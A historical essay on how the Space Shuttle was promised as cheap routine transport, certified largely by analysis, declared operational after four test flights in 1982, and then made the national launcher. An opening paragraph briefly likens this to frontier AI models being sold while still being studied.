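# Declaring the Space Shuttle operational while it was still experimental, and whether AI releases repeat the error

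## How the Shuttle came to be promised as routine transport, 1969–1981

The Space Shuttle was a partly reusable spacecraft that carried crews and cargo into low Earth orbit from 1981 to 2011. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), the civilian space agency of the United States, operated it. Two of the vehicles broke up in flight, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, killing all seven people aboard each. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that the Shuttle was still in development. It had never reached the "fully operational" status that President Ronald Reagan announced in July 1982, after four flights.

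That finding raises the general question of what happens when people treat a machine they are still learning about as one they already understand. The same question applies to frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, which companies sell as products while researchers are still finding out how they behave. The Shuttle's history is complete and thoroughly documented. It began with a promise about money, more than a decade before Reagan's speech.

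### What a vehicle's status decides

The purpose of a test flight is to gather information. Three X-15 rocket planes made 198 powered test flights between 1959 and 1968. According to *The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer, 1999), inspectors spent about two days after every flight looking for cracks, leaks, loose fasteners and signs of overheating, and what they found guided the repairs before the next one. Only test pilots flew the planes. In the early years the ground crew also ran the engine before each flight. Later, when they had years of engine runs to go on, they did so only after three flights, an engine change or major maintenance.

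A developmental vehicle is one whose operators are still learning from each flight how it behaves, so every flight is also a test, even if it carries a paying customer's satellite. Engineers inspect it after landing much as the X-15's inspectors did, and an unexplained result can delay the next launch. The people aboard know they are taking a test crew's risk, and the engineers who study the vehicle have the main say in whether it flies.

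Operational status removes most of this. The owners believe they understand the vehicle well enough to use it routinely on a schedule. Inspections cover only fixed items at fixed intervals, customers' dates determine the pace, and people with no flying background may ride. Managers who run a service now decide whether to launch, and they expect a reason for stopping. Williamson explains in *Developing the Space Shuttle* that "operational" meant, in theory, that the Shuttle needed little further development.

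Certification is a formal finding that a design, or a particular vehicle, meets a written set of requirements. The finding may rest on tests, calculations or both, and may cover only a single test flight. An airliner's manufacturer has to obtain certification from a government regulator, whereas NASA wrote the Shuttle's requirements itself and certified that the vehicle met them.

### Fifty flights a year

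The Shuttle began as a small part of a much larger plan. At the end of the 1960s NASA wanted a 12-person space station in orbit by 1975, then stations for 50 and 100 people, outposts around and on the Moon, and the means to explore Mars. A reusable vehicle would ferry the crews and supplies. In September 1969 a panel under Vice President Spiro Agnew endorsed such a vehicle, which would fly in an "airline-type mode", in Williamson's summary. President Richard Nixon turned down most of the programme because of its cost, according to NASA's own history. The station was postponed indefinitely and production of the Saturn V, the giant Moon rocket, ended, which left the Shuttle with no station or outposts to serve.

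NASA needed another reason to build the Shuttle, so it argued that the cost of each launch might fall steeply if one reusable vehicle launched every American civil, commercial and military satellite. The argument depended on the Department of Defense, which launched a large share of the satellites. The Department required a cargo bay 60 feet long, and wings that could carry the craft 1,100 miles to one side of its path during descent, so that it could land in California after a single polar orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that including military launches brought the projected traffic to 50 flights a year, enough to justify the investment "at least on paper".

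The projected flight rate had to be high because the White House budget office discounted future savings. It valued a saving S arriving t years from now at S/(1 + r)^t today, and for the space programme it set r, the discount rate, as high as 10 percent. At that rate, a dollar saved ten years later counts for about 39 cents. The Shuttle's development costs would fall in the 1970s and its savings in the 1980s, so the savings had to be very large, and the surest way to make them large was to assume a great many flights. Heppenheimer reproduces the office's August 1969 comparison of the Shuttle with the Titan III, an expendable (single-use) launch vehicle. It calculated that the Shuttle would earn a return of 1.5 percent at 28 flights a year and 9 percent at 55.

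NASA then hired Mathematica, a consulting firm founded by the economist Oskar Morgenstern, to make the full case. The traffic forecast was 736 flights between 1978 and 1990, or about 57 a year, at $4.6 million each. It was based on lists of what NASA, the Air Force and a satellite company hoped to launch as much as twenty years later. Even with that many flights, launches alone would cost more with the Shuttle, at $18.3 billion against $14.7 billion for existing rockets. The projected savings came from satellites, because engineers assumed that a roomy cargo bay, and astronauts who could check and repair the satellites, would let builders use heavier, cheaper, standard parts. This cut the projected cost of payloads from $43.6 billion to $25.9 billion. On those assumptions the Shuttle would break even at 506 flights, or 39 a year. A later version of the analysis, *Economic Analysis of the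 Space Shuttle System* (Heiss and Morgenstern, 1972), is dated 31 January 1972, nearly four weeks after Nixon announced his decision.

Few people at the budget office believed it. William Niskanen, who ran its evaluation division, thought the flight forecasts started at an incredible number and went up from there. Donald Rice, an assistant director, called the $4.6 million figure absurd. Joseph McGolrick of NASA recalled that the satellite owners the agency had contacted had no interest in refurbishing old satellites, which they regarded as garbage. Yet Heppenheimer points out that the budget office, like the Shuttle's supporters, accepted that engineers knew how to build a vehicle for cheap and routine access to space. Its objection was that the benefits would not repay the cost. The two sides argued mostly about how many flights the country would want, and much less about whether the Shuttle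 could fly that often.

The shared premise had reasonable support. X-15 crews had prepared an aircraft to fly again in as little as six working days. A test engine from the Apollo programme had started 103 times and run for six and a half hours without an overhaul. American Airlines and Pan American were part of the design teams and contributed their maintenance experience. But the X-15 never came near orbital speed, the new engine was to run at more than three times the pressure of Apollo's, and the airlines' experience was in maintaining aircraft that already worked.

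### The promise of January 1972

Nixon approved the Shuttle on 5 January 1972. In his statement, he said it would "revolutionize transportation into near space, by routinizing it", and that men and women with work to do in orbit would "commute" there. The accompanying fact sheet, in NASA's *Planned Development of the Space Shuttle Vehicle* (1972), estimated that the system would cost $5.5 billion to develop and less than $10 million a flight, and said that it should be operational by the end of the decade. Passengers would travel in shirtsleeves and need no special flight training, so NASA could send up scientists, doctors, artists and photographers.

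The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gives what have become the standard figures. It reports that at the start of 1972 NASA's leaders offered the White House a Shuttle that would cost $5.15 billion to develop and $7.7 million per flight, with each vehicle lasting 100 missions. The two prices appear to belong to different designs. In a budget-office memo that Heppenheimer prints, $7.7 million is the cost per flight of a version with liquid-fuelled boosters, which would cost $5.5 billion to develop. The $5.15 billion version, with solid-fuelled boosters, dates from March and would cost $10.4 million per flight. NASA had to choose between a lower development cost and a lower flight cost, and that choice shaped the vehicle.

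The economic case does not seem to have influenced Nixon much. He wanted aerospace jobs in states that mattered in the 1972 election, and he told NASA's chief, James Fletcher, that the nation would have to build the Shuttle even if it were a poor investment. NASA still came to plan around a high flight rate, which had first been discussed as a condition for breaking even. Woods (2003) found an early expectation within NASA of 75 flights a year by the end of the 1970s. Williamson records that in 1975 the agency set its first prices for customers by averaging costs over 572 flights between 1980 and 1991, or about 48 a year.

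### The vehicle

On the launch pad the Shuttle had four main pieces. The orbiter, the winged craft most people call the Shuttle, was about the size of a small airliner and held the crew cabin and the cargo bay. It was mounted on the side of the external tank, which carried liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen for the orbiter's three main engines. Two solid rocket boosters, each 149 feet tall, flanked the tank. They burned for about two minutes, then separated and came down on parachutes for ships to recover. The orbiter dropped the tank about nine minutes into the flight. The tank was the only large piece that NASA threw away. At the end of the mission the orbiter re-entered the atmosphere and glided to a runway.

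NASA first wanted a shuttle with two piloted, winged stages, both fully reusable. It would have been simpler to operate than the Shuttle NASA eventually built, but far harder to build, at an estimated cost of $10–12 billion. In May 1971 the budget office told the agency to count on no more than $5 billion over five years. Designers responded by moving the fuel into tanks outside the orbiter. This let them make the orbiter smaller, because hydrogen is so light that it fills nearly three-quarters of the propellant volume. They also replaced titanium, which withstands 650 °F, with aluminium, which every aircraft maker knew how to work. This made the orbiter cheaper but more dependent on its heat shield, since aluminium withstands only about 300 °F.

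That shield consisted of more than 30,000 tiles of foamed silica with a glass coating, most of them about 15 centimetres square, each cut to fit its place. The tiles were brittle, and technicians had to bond them to a metal skin that flexed in flight. Panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant composite of carbon fibre in carbon, covered the nose and the front edges of the wings, where re-entry heating was worst. Designers expected launch and flight to damage tiles and budgeted for replacements. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Changing NASA*, argues that this early choice had lasting effects, because engineers were already thinking of tile damage as a maintenance matter before the first Shuttle flew.

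The choice of boosters shows the pressure of the budget most clearly. Developing solid-fuel boosters would cost $350 million, against $1.08 billion or $1.4 billion for the two liquid-fuelled options. Solid motors were simple and the military had long experience with them, but no piloted spacecraft had used them before, and a crew cannot shut one down once it is lit. The motors were also too large to cast and ship whole, so the manufacturer made them in segments, and technicians stacked and pinned these together at the launch site. The contractor McDonnell Douglas reviewed 2,128 earlier firings of solid motors and found 13 failures relevant to the Shuttle. It judged that a crew could usually survive such a failure, but that there might be no time to detect it and abort if hot gas burned through the casing next to the fuel tank or the orbiter. This was a particular hazard at the joints between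 segments.

Thirteen failures in 2,128 firings is one in 164. With two boosters on every flight, that rate would mean a booster failure about once in 82 flights, or every 20 months at 50 flights a year. The comparison is rough, since most of those motors were smaller and the contractor listed remedies for each fault. Still, it shows how demanding the promised flight rate was, because a failure rate that is excellent for a missile is poor for an airline. The March estimates still included $260 million for extra rockets to help a crew escape in an emergency. Heppenheimer recounts that a budget-office economist thought the case for them weak, and they soon disappeared from the design. After the Challenger accident, the Los Angeles Times reported in *NASA Rejected Seamless Rocket to Save Money* that the agency had also passed over a booster without joints because of cost.

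The Shuttle lacked an escape system partly because of money and partly because of what NASA expected the vehicle to become. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that early studies assumed the Shuttle would be fully operational, like an airliner, and airliners do not carry ejection seats. NASA also believed it would be far safer than any earlier spacecraft. The agency therefore decided to provide ejection seats for the two pilots on the test flights but none for later crews, a decision it made ten years before anyone could know whether the Shuttle merited operational status. Even the pilots' seats might not have helped during launch, since anyone who ejected might pass through the boosters' exhaust.

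### Certified in parts

Aircraft designers can approach a new machine's limits by flying it a little faster each time, but an orbital rocket has to reach about 17,500 miles an hour on its first attempt or fall back. NASA had therefore flown Mercury, Gemini and Apollo spacecraft uncrewed before putting astronauts aboard. The Shuttle programme skipped this step. Engineers tested the main engines, boosters, tank and orbiter separately on the ground, then certified the assembled system by analysis, using mathematical models of how the pieces would behave together.

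There were partial exceptions. From April 1978 NASA fired three engines together on a test stand, fed from a real external tank. In 1977 Enterprise, an orbiter not equipped for spaceflight, rode up on the back of a Boeing 747 and glided back to land five times with a crew aboard. The first glide lasted five minutes. The glides showed that the orbiter could handle and land at low speed, but they did not test launch, orbit or re-entry, for which NASA still relied on calculation.

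NASA could have flown the first orbital mission under automatic control. Williamson gives several reasons it did not. Its engineers were confident in the vehicle, and the astronauts, who had not flown since 1975, pressed to go. Equipment for an automatic landing would have added weight and cost, and might have made the results harder to interpret. These reasons had merit, and a pilot can sometimes save a craft that a computer would lose. But the decision put two people aboard for the first test of the models as a whole.

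Meanwhile, the Shuttle's main engines were giving trouble. The hydrogen pump in each engine had to produce nearly 75,000 horsepower from a unit the size of an outboard motor, and its turbine blades tended to crack. A fire destroyed an engine in December 1978. A review committee under Eugene Covert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already advised NASA to drop its goal of launching with the engines at 109 percent of full power. Fletcher, by then out of office, had also raised concerns in 1977 about whether the agency had the right people working on launch reliability and safety.

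The tiles took even longer. In March 1979 NASA flew Columbia, the first orbiter meant for space, from the factory in California to Florida with only 24,000 of its tiles in place, to appear to be on schedule for launch. Technicians then worked round the clock, six days a week, to fit the rest. As engineers learned more about the forces of launch, they began to fear that tiles would come loose, and the agency started work on a repair kit for use in orbit. The first launch slipped from March 1978 to 1979, to 1980, and then to the spring of 1981. A historian quoted by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributes one year of the delay to budget cuts, one to the engines and one to the tiles.

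Some officials in President Jimmy Carter's budget office wanted to cancel the programme. It survived a White House review in 1979 largely because the country needed the Shuttle to launch the satellites that would verify an arms treaty with the Soviet Union. Development cost about 15 percent more than the $5.15 billion NASA had promised, after adjusting for inflation, which was a small overrun for a project of this kind. NASA had also promised that the Shuttle would fly nearly every week at a few million dollars a flight, and this was still untested when computer trouble stopped the first countdown on 10 April 1981. John Young and Robert Crippen took Columbia up two days later.

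## The four test flights and the declaration of July 1982

Young and Crippen's launch on 12 April 1981 began a series of orbital flight tests, the first trials of the assembled Shuttle. According to NASA's account, the flights were meant to verify the Shuttle's performance in space and establish that it was ready for operational duty. Engineers drew up more than 1,100 tests and measurements. Some were long trials of the robot arm or the thrusters, but many others only required a part, such as a valve or a tile, to work normally during the flight.

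NASA called the missions STS-1 to STS-4, after the Space Transportation System, its formal name for the Shuttle and its supporting equipment. All four used Columbia and carried a crew of two, a commander and a pilot. Planners made each flight somewhat harder than the last, with more cargo and a more stressful ascent. Peak aerodynamic pressure rose from 607 pounds per square foot on STS-1 to 703 on STS-4, below the operational limit of 819.

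### Columbia's four missions

STS-1 lasted 54 hours, and its main goal was to get up and down safely. Its cargo was measuring instruments. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A brief look at the four Space Shuttle flights*, the crew met all 135 of the flight's objectives.

The instruments also showed that some of the engineers' predictions were wrong. At ignition, the boosters sent a pressure wave back at the orbiter, and near the launch pad it was up to four times as strong as expected. NASA had poured water onto the platform and into the trenches below to absorb the sound. For the next launch, engineers sprayed water directly into the exhaust and laid water troughs across the exhaust openings, which cut the pressure to between 20 and 30 percent of its original level. Columbia was also about 3,000 metres too high when its main engines shut down, because wind-tunnel models could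 not reproduce how hot exhaust gases keep burning in the open air. During the return, the computers automatically tilted the flap beneath the engines 14 degrees to hold the nose at the right angle, although engineers had predicted 8 or 9. These discrepancies did no serious harm, but they all concerned how the complete vehicle behaved in flight, which NASA had certified by calculation.

The tiles caused more public concern. When the crew opened the cargo bay doors, television cameras showed gaps on the pods at the rear of the orbiter. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counts 16 tiles lost and 148 damaged. *NASA Historical Data Book Volume V* (Rumerman, 1999) gives about 400 with minor damage, of which about 200 needed replacing. Technicians had already judged half of those 200 fit for only one flight. NASA puts the number replaced at about 300. The counts probably include different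 kinds of damage. The missing tiles came from areas that stay fairly cool during re-entry, and technicians had not yet treated them to strengthen their bond to the skin. No treated tile came off during the four flights.

Films and crew reports led engineers to blame most of the damage on ice and insulation falling from the external tank, and on debris flying up from the launch pad. NASA cleaned the pad, removed some hardware on which ice formed from the tank, and removed a type of insulation that kept coming loose from the boosters. These changes reduced the number of impacts but did not end them, and fewer than 40 tiles needed replacing after STS-4.

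Joe Engle and Richard Truly flew STS-2 in November 1981, proving that an orbiter could return to space. A clogged oil filter had delayed the launch by more than a week. Soon after they reached orbit, a blocked water line caused one of the three fuel cells that made Columbia's electricity to fail, and NASA cut the five-day mission to 54 hours. Rumerman reports that the crew still met about 90 percent of the major objectives, but completed only 60 percent of the tests that needed their involvement in orbit. They moved the 15-metre robot arm for the first time, without lifting anything.

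When engineers took the STS-2 boosters apart, they found that hot gas had eroded one of the rubber O-rings sealing the joints of the right-hand booster. This was the first O-ring erosion in flight, and the start of the problem that destroyed Challenger four years later. NASA's account of the test series covers the boosters' thrust, timing and parachutes, but leaves out the O-ring damage.

STS-3, flown by Jack Lousma and Gordon Fullerton in March 1982, mainly tested how the orbiter Columbia responded to heat and cold. The crew held it in fixed positions for long periods, including 80 hours with its nose to the Sun, while sensors recorded how the structure warmed and cooled. Columbia withstood the temperatures better than engineers had predicted. But after 23 hours in cold shadow, one of the cargo bay doors would not latch, and an orbiter cannot re-enter with its doors open. The cold had apparently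 bent the vehicle slightly into a banana shape. The crew turned the bay towards the Sun for 15 minutes, rolled the orbiter to even out its temperature, and closed the door. NASA made this the standard procedure.

Rain had flooded the dry lakebed at Edwards Air Force Base in California, so NASA sent Columbia to White Sands in New Mexico, where high winds added an eighth day to the mission. The automatic landing system flew the approach down to 39 metres. The commander then took over, and the nose went to the wrong angle. NASA decided that later crews should not take control so close to the ground.

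Columbia needed many repairs after STS-3, even though the flight was successful. NASA's *Space Shuttle Mission STS-4 Press Kit* (1982) lists a faulty radio, a faulty toilet and gypsum sand from the desert runway in the small steering thrusters. Technicians replaced 12 of the thrusters and a fuel pump that had a cracked turbine blade, a kind of fault that had also occurred during engine development. According to AmericaSpace's *A Hundred Flights …* (2014), 36 tiles and pieces of 14 others were missing. Columbia nevertheless spent only 42 days in its processing hangar before STS-4, down from 104 before STS-2.

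Ken Mattingly and Henry Hartsfield took off on STS-4 on 27 June 1982, the first Shuttle launch to go on time. A hailstorm had pitted Columbia's tiles on the pad, and the holes had let in about 540 kilograms of rainwater. After launch, NASA changed some of the planned heat tests so that the Sun could dry the underside before the water froze and damaged more tiles.

Strong vibrations set off the explosive bolts that were supposed to release the parachutes at splashdown, so both boosters hit the sea too fast and sank. AmericaSpace's *Doing Tab November* (2022) reports that an underwater camera photographed the wreckage, but that retrieving it would have cost too much. Engineers therefore could not open the joints to check for the kind of erosion they had found after STS-2.

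| Flight | Dates | Crew | Cargo (tonnes) | Peak pressure in ascent (lb per sq ft) | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-1 | 12–14 April 1981 | Young, Crippen | 4.9 | 607 | Booster pressure wave; lost and damaged tiles |
| STS-2 | 12–14 November 1981 | Engle, Truly | 8.9 | 640 | Fuel cell failure; O-ring erosion |
| STS-3 | 22–30 March 1982 | Lousma, Fullerton | 10.2 | 650 | Door would not latch; lost tiles; nose-angle error at landing |
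| STS-4 | 27 June–4 July 1982 | Mattingly, Hartsfield | 11.0 | 703 | Hail damage; both boosters sank |

### What was still untested

NASA judged the series a success, with nearly 95 percent of its objectives met. Columbia had flown for about 470 hours, and the crews had tried almost every system under heat, cold and simulated failures. But Columbia spent most of those hours coasting in orbit. The climb on main engines takes less than nine minutes, so four launches provided little more than half an hour of experience with the most violent part of the flight.

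The heaviest cargo on the four flights weighed 11 tonnes, less than 40 percent of the 29 tonnes the Shuttle was supposed to carry. NASA did not expect to reach the full figure until its third orbiter, Discovery. The robot arm was also meant to move 29 tonnes, but no crew had used it to lift even half a tonne. NASA's list of things still to try included spacewalks, crews of seven, satellite repairs, landings in Florida and launches from California. No orbiter had landed under full computer control or in a crosswind, although NASA had called a crosswind landing "highly desirable" for STS-4. None of the four launches was in winter.

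NASA also had very little experience of reusing the shuttle. Columbia had flown four of its promised 100 missions. Its smallest steering thrusters were designed to last 37 missions, but after the fourth mission engineers found that the protective coating had worn badly on two of them, and NASA replaced the whole set. NASA was about to put a fleet into service, though none of the other orbiters had been into space.

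NASA could close some of these gaps only by using the Shuttle for its intended work, since nobody can show that a spacecraft can repair satellites until it repairs one. But wear, weather and differences between orbiters might affect any flight, whatever its cargo, and the way to learn about them was to keep inspecting each vehicle as closely as before.

NASA originally planned six test missions, with Mattingly and Hartsfield flying the fifth, according to AmericaSpace. The agency later reduced the number to four. In its June 1982 press kit, issued before STS-4 launched, NASA called the mission the "fourth and final development flight" and said the Shuttle would become operational with the fifth flight, in November. NASA's account of the test series doesn't specify how reliable the Shuttle had to be, or how many unexplained faults would have required another test flight. The change of status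 came at a fixed point in the schedule, and it is hard to see what STS-4 could have revealed, short of a disaster or a very serious fault, that would have stopped it.

Mattingly remembered the landing date as fixed too. NASA's leaders wanted Columbia to land on Independence Day, whatever day it took off, because the President would be there. AmericaSpace quotes Mattingly's recollection that "if you didn't do any of your test mission, that's okay". He was probably exaggerating, since the mission completed most of its work.

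### Independence Day, 1982

Reagan spoke at Edwards shortly after Columbia landed, to a crowd of more than 45,000, according to NASA's *STS-4* page. He compared the landing to the golden spike that completed the first railroad across the United States. He said, "The test flights are over. The groundwork has been laid." From the next flight, Columbia and her sister ships would be "fully operational, ready to provide economical and routine access to space" (Reagan Library transcript, 1982). During the ceremony Challenger, a sister ship that had not yet flown in space, took off for Florida on the back of a Boeing 747.

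The White House issued a new national space policy the same day. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident quotes two sentences from it. One made the Shuttle the main launcher for military and civil government missions. The other gave the programme's first priority as "to make the system fully operational and cost-effective". People remembered the speech, which promised this for the next flight, but the policy was closer to the evidence in treating it as a goal.

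The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gives two reasons for declaring the Shuttle operational so early. The first was that NASA wanted quick approval for a space station, its next big programme for astronauts, and the station would not move forward while the Shuttle still counted as developmental. The second was Ariane, the European Space Agency's new expendable launch vehicle, which had first flown in December 1979 and by 1982 was competing with the Shuttle for commercial satellites. Customers would presumably be more willing to book a vehicle in regular service than one still in testing.

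Good evidence supports the first reason. Mattingly (2002), in *NASA Johnson Space Center Oral History Project*, recalled that people had been "working their tails off" to get the station into Reagan's speech. He also remembered Reagan announcing the station that day, but in the transcript Reagan spoke only of "establishing a more permanent presence in space", and he did not approve a station until January 1984. The lobbying Mattingly describes still fits the board's explanation, as do two statements by James Beggs, the head of NASA.

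On 5 May 1982, after three test flights, Beggs told a Senate subcommittee that NASA's highest priority was to "complete development of the Shuttle and turn it into an operational system". In September 1983, while arguing for the space station, he said there was no compelling reason it had to start in 1985 rather than a year or two later, and that NASA could begin at any time. "The point that we have made", he said, "is that the Shuttle is now operational."

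The commission cited these statements as evidence that NASA's managers were determined to prove the Shuttle operational. The statements do not contradict each other, because a goal in 1982 could have been achieved by 1983. Five missions had flown in between, including Challenger's first flights and the first spacewalk from a Shuttle. But each statement also suited Beggs's budget request at the time, since he needed money to finish the Shuttle in 1982 and a year later needed Congress to believe that the work was done.

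### What "operational" could reasonably mean

In its account of the test flights, NASA used "operational" in a narrower sense, to mean that the needs of the payload would now take precedence over tests of the spacecraft. The agency said openly that testing would continue. It left the special test instruments in Columbia for STS-5, planned to keep them on the boosters until STS-10, and expected engineers to go on refining their models for many flights. On this reading, Reagan was correctly announcing the end of one phase of the programme.

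This defence is fair. The country had built the Shuttle to carry payloads, and after four successful missions it would have been wasteful to keep launching it with the cargo bay half empty. Engineers would also learn things from carrying customers' satellites that they could not learn from another set of test instruments. If nobody could use a vehicle until its makers understood it completely, almost no new vehicle could be used.

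A change in priorities affects how people treat the vehicle. NASA shortened the time between flights partly by reducing the number of tests on critical systems as they proved reliable in flight. It also stopped checking both the main and the backup equipment on the ground before every launch, and instead alternated between them from flight to flight. These changes make sense for a system with a long record, but the Shuttle had flown only four times, and each flight had led engineers to change something.

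Reagan also did more than declare the test phase over. With the words "economical and routine," he made a claim about the vehicle itself, and the case for a space station depended on that stronger claim. If the Shuttle still needed the constant attention of NASA's best engineers, it was much harder to argue that the agency was ready for another project of the same size.

Some of the people who flew the Shuttle were sceptical. Bryan O'Connor, a Marine Corps test pilot who had joined NASA as an astronaut candidate in 1980, told Mattingly he did not see how anyone could have enough confidence in it after "such a short test program". Mattingly told him not to worry about the rhetoric from headquarters, and said they both knew that "it will take a hundred flights before this thing will be operational". O'Connor told this story many years later, after the accidents had made such doubts look wise,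 so it is weaker evidence than a memo from 1982 would be. The astronauts spoke differently in public. Hartsfield stood beside Reagan at Edwards and praised "a fully operational space transportation system". He may well have meant it, since he also said that Columbia had performed far beyond his expectations.

O'Connor's doubts came from his work on the Navy's testing of new planes before he joined NASA, where he later became chief of safety. O'Connor (2007), in *NASA at 50 Oral History Project*, recalled that the F-18 fighter and the AV-8B Harrier jump jet each made "a couple of thousand flights" over several years before the Navy declared them operational and handed them to ordinary squadrons. Airliner testing was shorter, but still long by the Shuttle's standards. Boeing's 767 first flew in September 1981, between STS-1 and STS-2, and American regulators certified it at the end of July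 1982, after ten months of flying with several aircraft.

Comparing 2,000 flights with four overstates the difference, since many of a fighter's test flights examine a single point, while every Shuttle mission covered the whole range of speeds and yielded hundreds of measurements. NASA also could not have flown as many tests as the Navy. The Shuttle never flew more than nine times in a calendar year, and at that rate 2,000 test flights would have taken more than two centuries. O'Connor thought a spacecraft needed many more than four flights, though not a thousand. In 2007, after more than 110 missions, he still placed the Shuttle somewhere in "mid to late flight test".

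The more important difference may be what happens after testing. Airlines and squadrons fly the same type of aircraft over and over, with standard training and maintenance. NASA's history of its Johnson Space Center concludes that the Shuttle could never be operational in that sense. Each mission needed its own software, crew training and changes for the payload, and technicians had to examine and repair the orbiter after each landing. More test flights would have exposed more faults but would not have removed that work.

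O'Connor said NASA should "act more like a flight test community for the foreseeable future", with close engineering oversight however familiar the equipment seemed. In 1982 the agency could have sold space in the cargo bay for satellites and still treated every mission as a test, with the time and staff to follow up what it learned from each one. This would have meant fewer flights and a weaker sales pitch, at a time when NASA was promising customers a regular service. On 11 November 1982 Columbia took off on STS-5, with a crew of four and two commercial satellites.

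## The Shuttle as national launcher and commercial carrier, 1982–1986

The crew of STS-5 released both satellites successfully, making the Shuttle's first commercial deliveries. By then, government policy was to launch almost everything on the Shuttle. The White House's *National Space Policy* (1982), issued as National Security Decision Directive 42 on the day of Reagan's speech, required agencies to complete the move to the Shuttle "as expeditiously as practical" and design their spacecraft to suit it. Agencies could keep using expendable rockets only until the Shuttle could meet their needs, though the directive allowed special launchers if national security required them.

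The policy predated Reagan's presidency. Edward Aldridge, who was under secretary of the Air Force during the dispute that followed, dates it in *Assured Access* to a directive that President Carter signed in May 1978. He recalls that officials had promised Carter a vehicle that would cost about a third as much to launch as a comparable rocket and could fly again after seven days of maintenance, with five orbiters making about 55 flights a year. Some people at the Pentagon doubted these figures, but its leaders believed Congress would pay for the Shuttle only if national security depended on it.

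Satellite designs then made the policy hard to reverse. NASA charged for the length of cargo bay a satellite took up, so builders made satellites short and wide to fill the 15-foot-wide bay, and many became too large or heavy for existing rockets. Aldridge also recalls that Congress refused to approve new military satellites unless they were designed only for the Shuttle.

Meanwhile, expendable rockets were going out of production. In March 1983 the Air Force told a House subcommittee that if the sixth Shuttle flight succeeded, it would drop two Titans from its budget and close the production line at the end of the year. In a directive held by the Reagan Library, the government offered to help private companies take over the expendable rockets, but they would have to compete with a Shuttle whose prices the government set. By February 1985, production of American expendable rockets was due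 to end completely in 1986, according to the Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Space Initiative* (1985).

### The Air Force asks for a second launcher

By the second half of 1983 the Air Force had lost much of its confidence in the Shuttle. Aldridge reports that preparing an orbiter for its next flight took about sixty days instead of seven, and more than 6,000 people, nearly four times as many as expected. The orbiters could carry almost 20 percent less than promised, and only Discovery and Atlantis would be able to lift every military payload. He also quotes a February 1983 memo in which NASA's deputy administrator admitted that in the 1970s the agency had "inflated the mission model far beyond any realistic limits" to make flights look cheaper. Nixon's budget officials had refused at the time to believe the mission model, which was the forecast of flights.

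If each orbiter needed sixty days between launches, it could fly six times a year, and the fleet of four could fly at most 24 times. If NASA lost one orbiter, the country would lose a quarter of its launch capacity.

In January 1984 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wrote to Reagan that relying on the Shuttle alone was a "serious mistake" and asked for a small number of expendable rockets. The strategy he issued soon afterwards described total reliance on the Shuttle as "an unacceptable national security risk" (quoted in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Assuring Access to Space*, 1984). Aldridge argued that a technical fault might ground the fleet, and that the military could not launch an urgent satellite without taking a commercial customer off a flight. He also wanted to keep the rocket industry in business.

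NASA's head, James Beggs, was furious. He thought the Air Force meant to abandon the Shuttle, which would leave other users paying more for each flight. NASA officials also produced figures showing that expendable rockets failed more often than the Shuttle, which had a success rate of 100 percent but had flown only about ten times.

NASA then proposed its own expendable launchers, built from Shuttle parts. One of them, the SRB-X, would have used two of the Shuttle's solid rocket boosters. The Department of Defense objected that a backup sharing the Shuttle's parts, factories and launch site would share many of its risks. The Challenger accident later strengthened this objection, since a failed booster joint destroyed the orbiter and the same fault would presumably have grounded the SRB-X.

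Aldridge was a main figure in this fight, and some of his harsher claims rest on private conversations, including that NASA officials warned contractors not to bid for the Air Force's rocket. His main argument has independent support. In September 1984, a National Research Council study that Congress had requested backed the need for a second launcher. The February 1985 papers also confirm that NASA wanted another year of study, while Weinberger and the military chiefs thought the delay would leave them without an industry to buy from.

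The two sides settled on 14 February 1985, and Reagan approved the agreement eleven days later. Under the White House's *National Security Launch Strategy* (1985), the Air Force would buy ten expendable rockets and launch about two a year from 1988 to 1992. In return, the Department of Defense promised to use at least a third of all Shuttle flights for ten years. Although Reagan had declared the Shuttle fully operational two and a half years earlier, the agencies were also to work together to make it "fully operational and cost-effective", with a target of 24 flights a year.

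The Air Force chose a larger Titan, due to be ready in October 1988, so until then the Shuttle would have almost no backup for launching the heaviest satellites. Expendable rockets were also risky. In August 1985, an existing Titan model failed during launch and dropped a secret payload into the Pacific.

### Selling space in the cargo bay

NASA also marketed the Shuttle to commercial customers, describing it in the 1983 brochure *We Deliver* as "the most reliable, flexible, and cost-effective launch system in the world". By the end of 1985 the Shuttle had launched 24 communications satellites and had orders for another 44, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. Its astronauts could also provide services that no other launcher offered. In November 1984 a crew brought home two satellites that had been stranded in the wrong orbit, a mission NASA had conceived and flown within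 ten months.

The Shuttle's main rival was Arianespace, which sold launches on the Ariane rocket. Arianespace was backed by 11 European countries and planned to win a third of the market over the next decade, so NASA had a reason to keep its own prices low. The Columbia board reports that NASA charged $42 million for a launch that cost more than three times as much.

Eric Hanushek (1985), then deputy director of the Congressional Budget Office, gave slightly different figures in testimony to Congress that March. He put the current price at $38 million plus fees, in 1982 dollars. He put the cost of adding one more flight to the schedule at $42 million, and the full cost per flight, including a share of everything spent on developing and building the system, at $150 million. The board may have added the fees to the price, or confused the price with the cost of an added flight. Either way, customers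 were paying much less than the full cost.

NASA had fixed prices for its first customers using a cost estimate from June 1976. *NASA Must Reconsider Operations Pricing Policy To Compensate For Cost Growth*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the projected cost of an average launch had risen 73 percent by September 1980. The auditors expected NASA to subsidize other users by $1.2 billion through 1985, in 1975 dollars. NASA raised the price to $71 million for launches from 1986 to 1988 and proposed $87 million for the following three years.

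Hanushek's estimates also show why NASA cared so much about the flight rate. They fit the formula 42 + 2,592/*n*, which gives the full cost of each flight in millions of 1982 dollars when the Shuttle flies *n* times a year. The 42 is the cost of one more flight, and the second term is each flight's share of about $2.6 billion a year in fixed costs. Each flight would cost $150 million at 24 flights a year, $186 million at 18, and $258 million at 12. At nine flights, the total for 1985, it would cost $330 million. That last figure is only a rough guide, because Hanushek was estimating costs for 1989, but it suggests that the board's "more than three times" may be an understatement.

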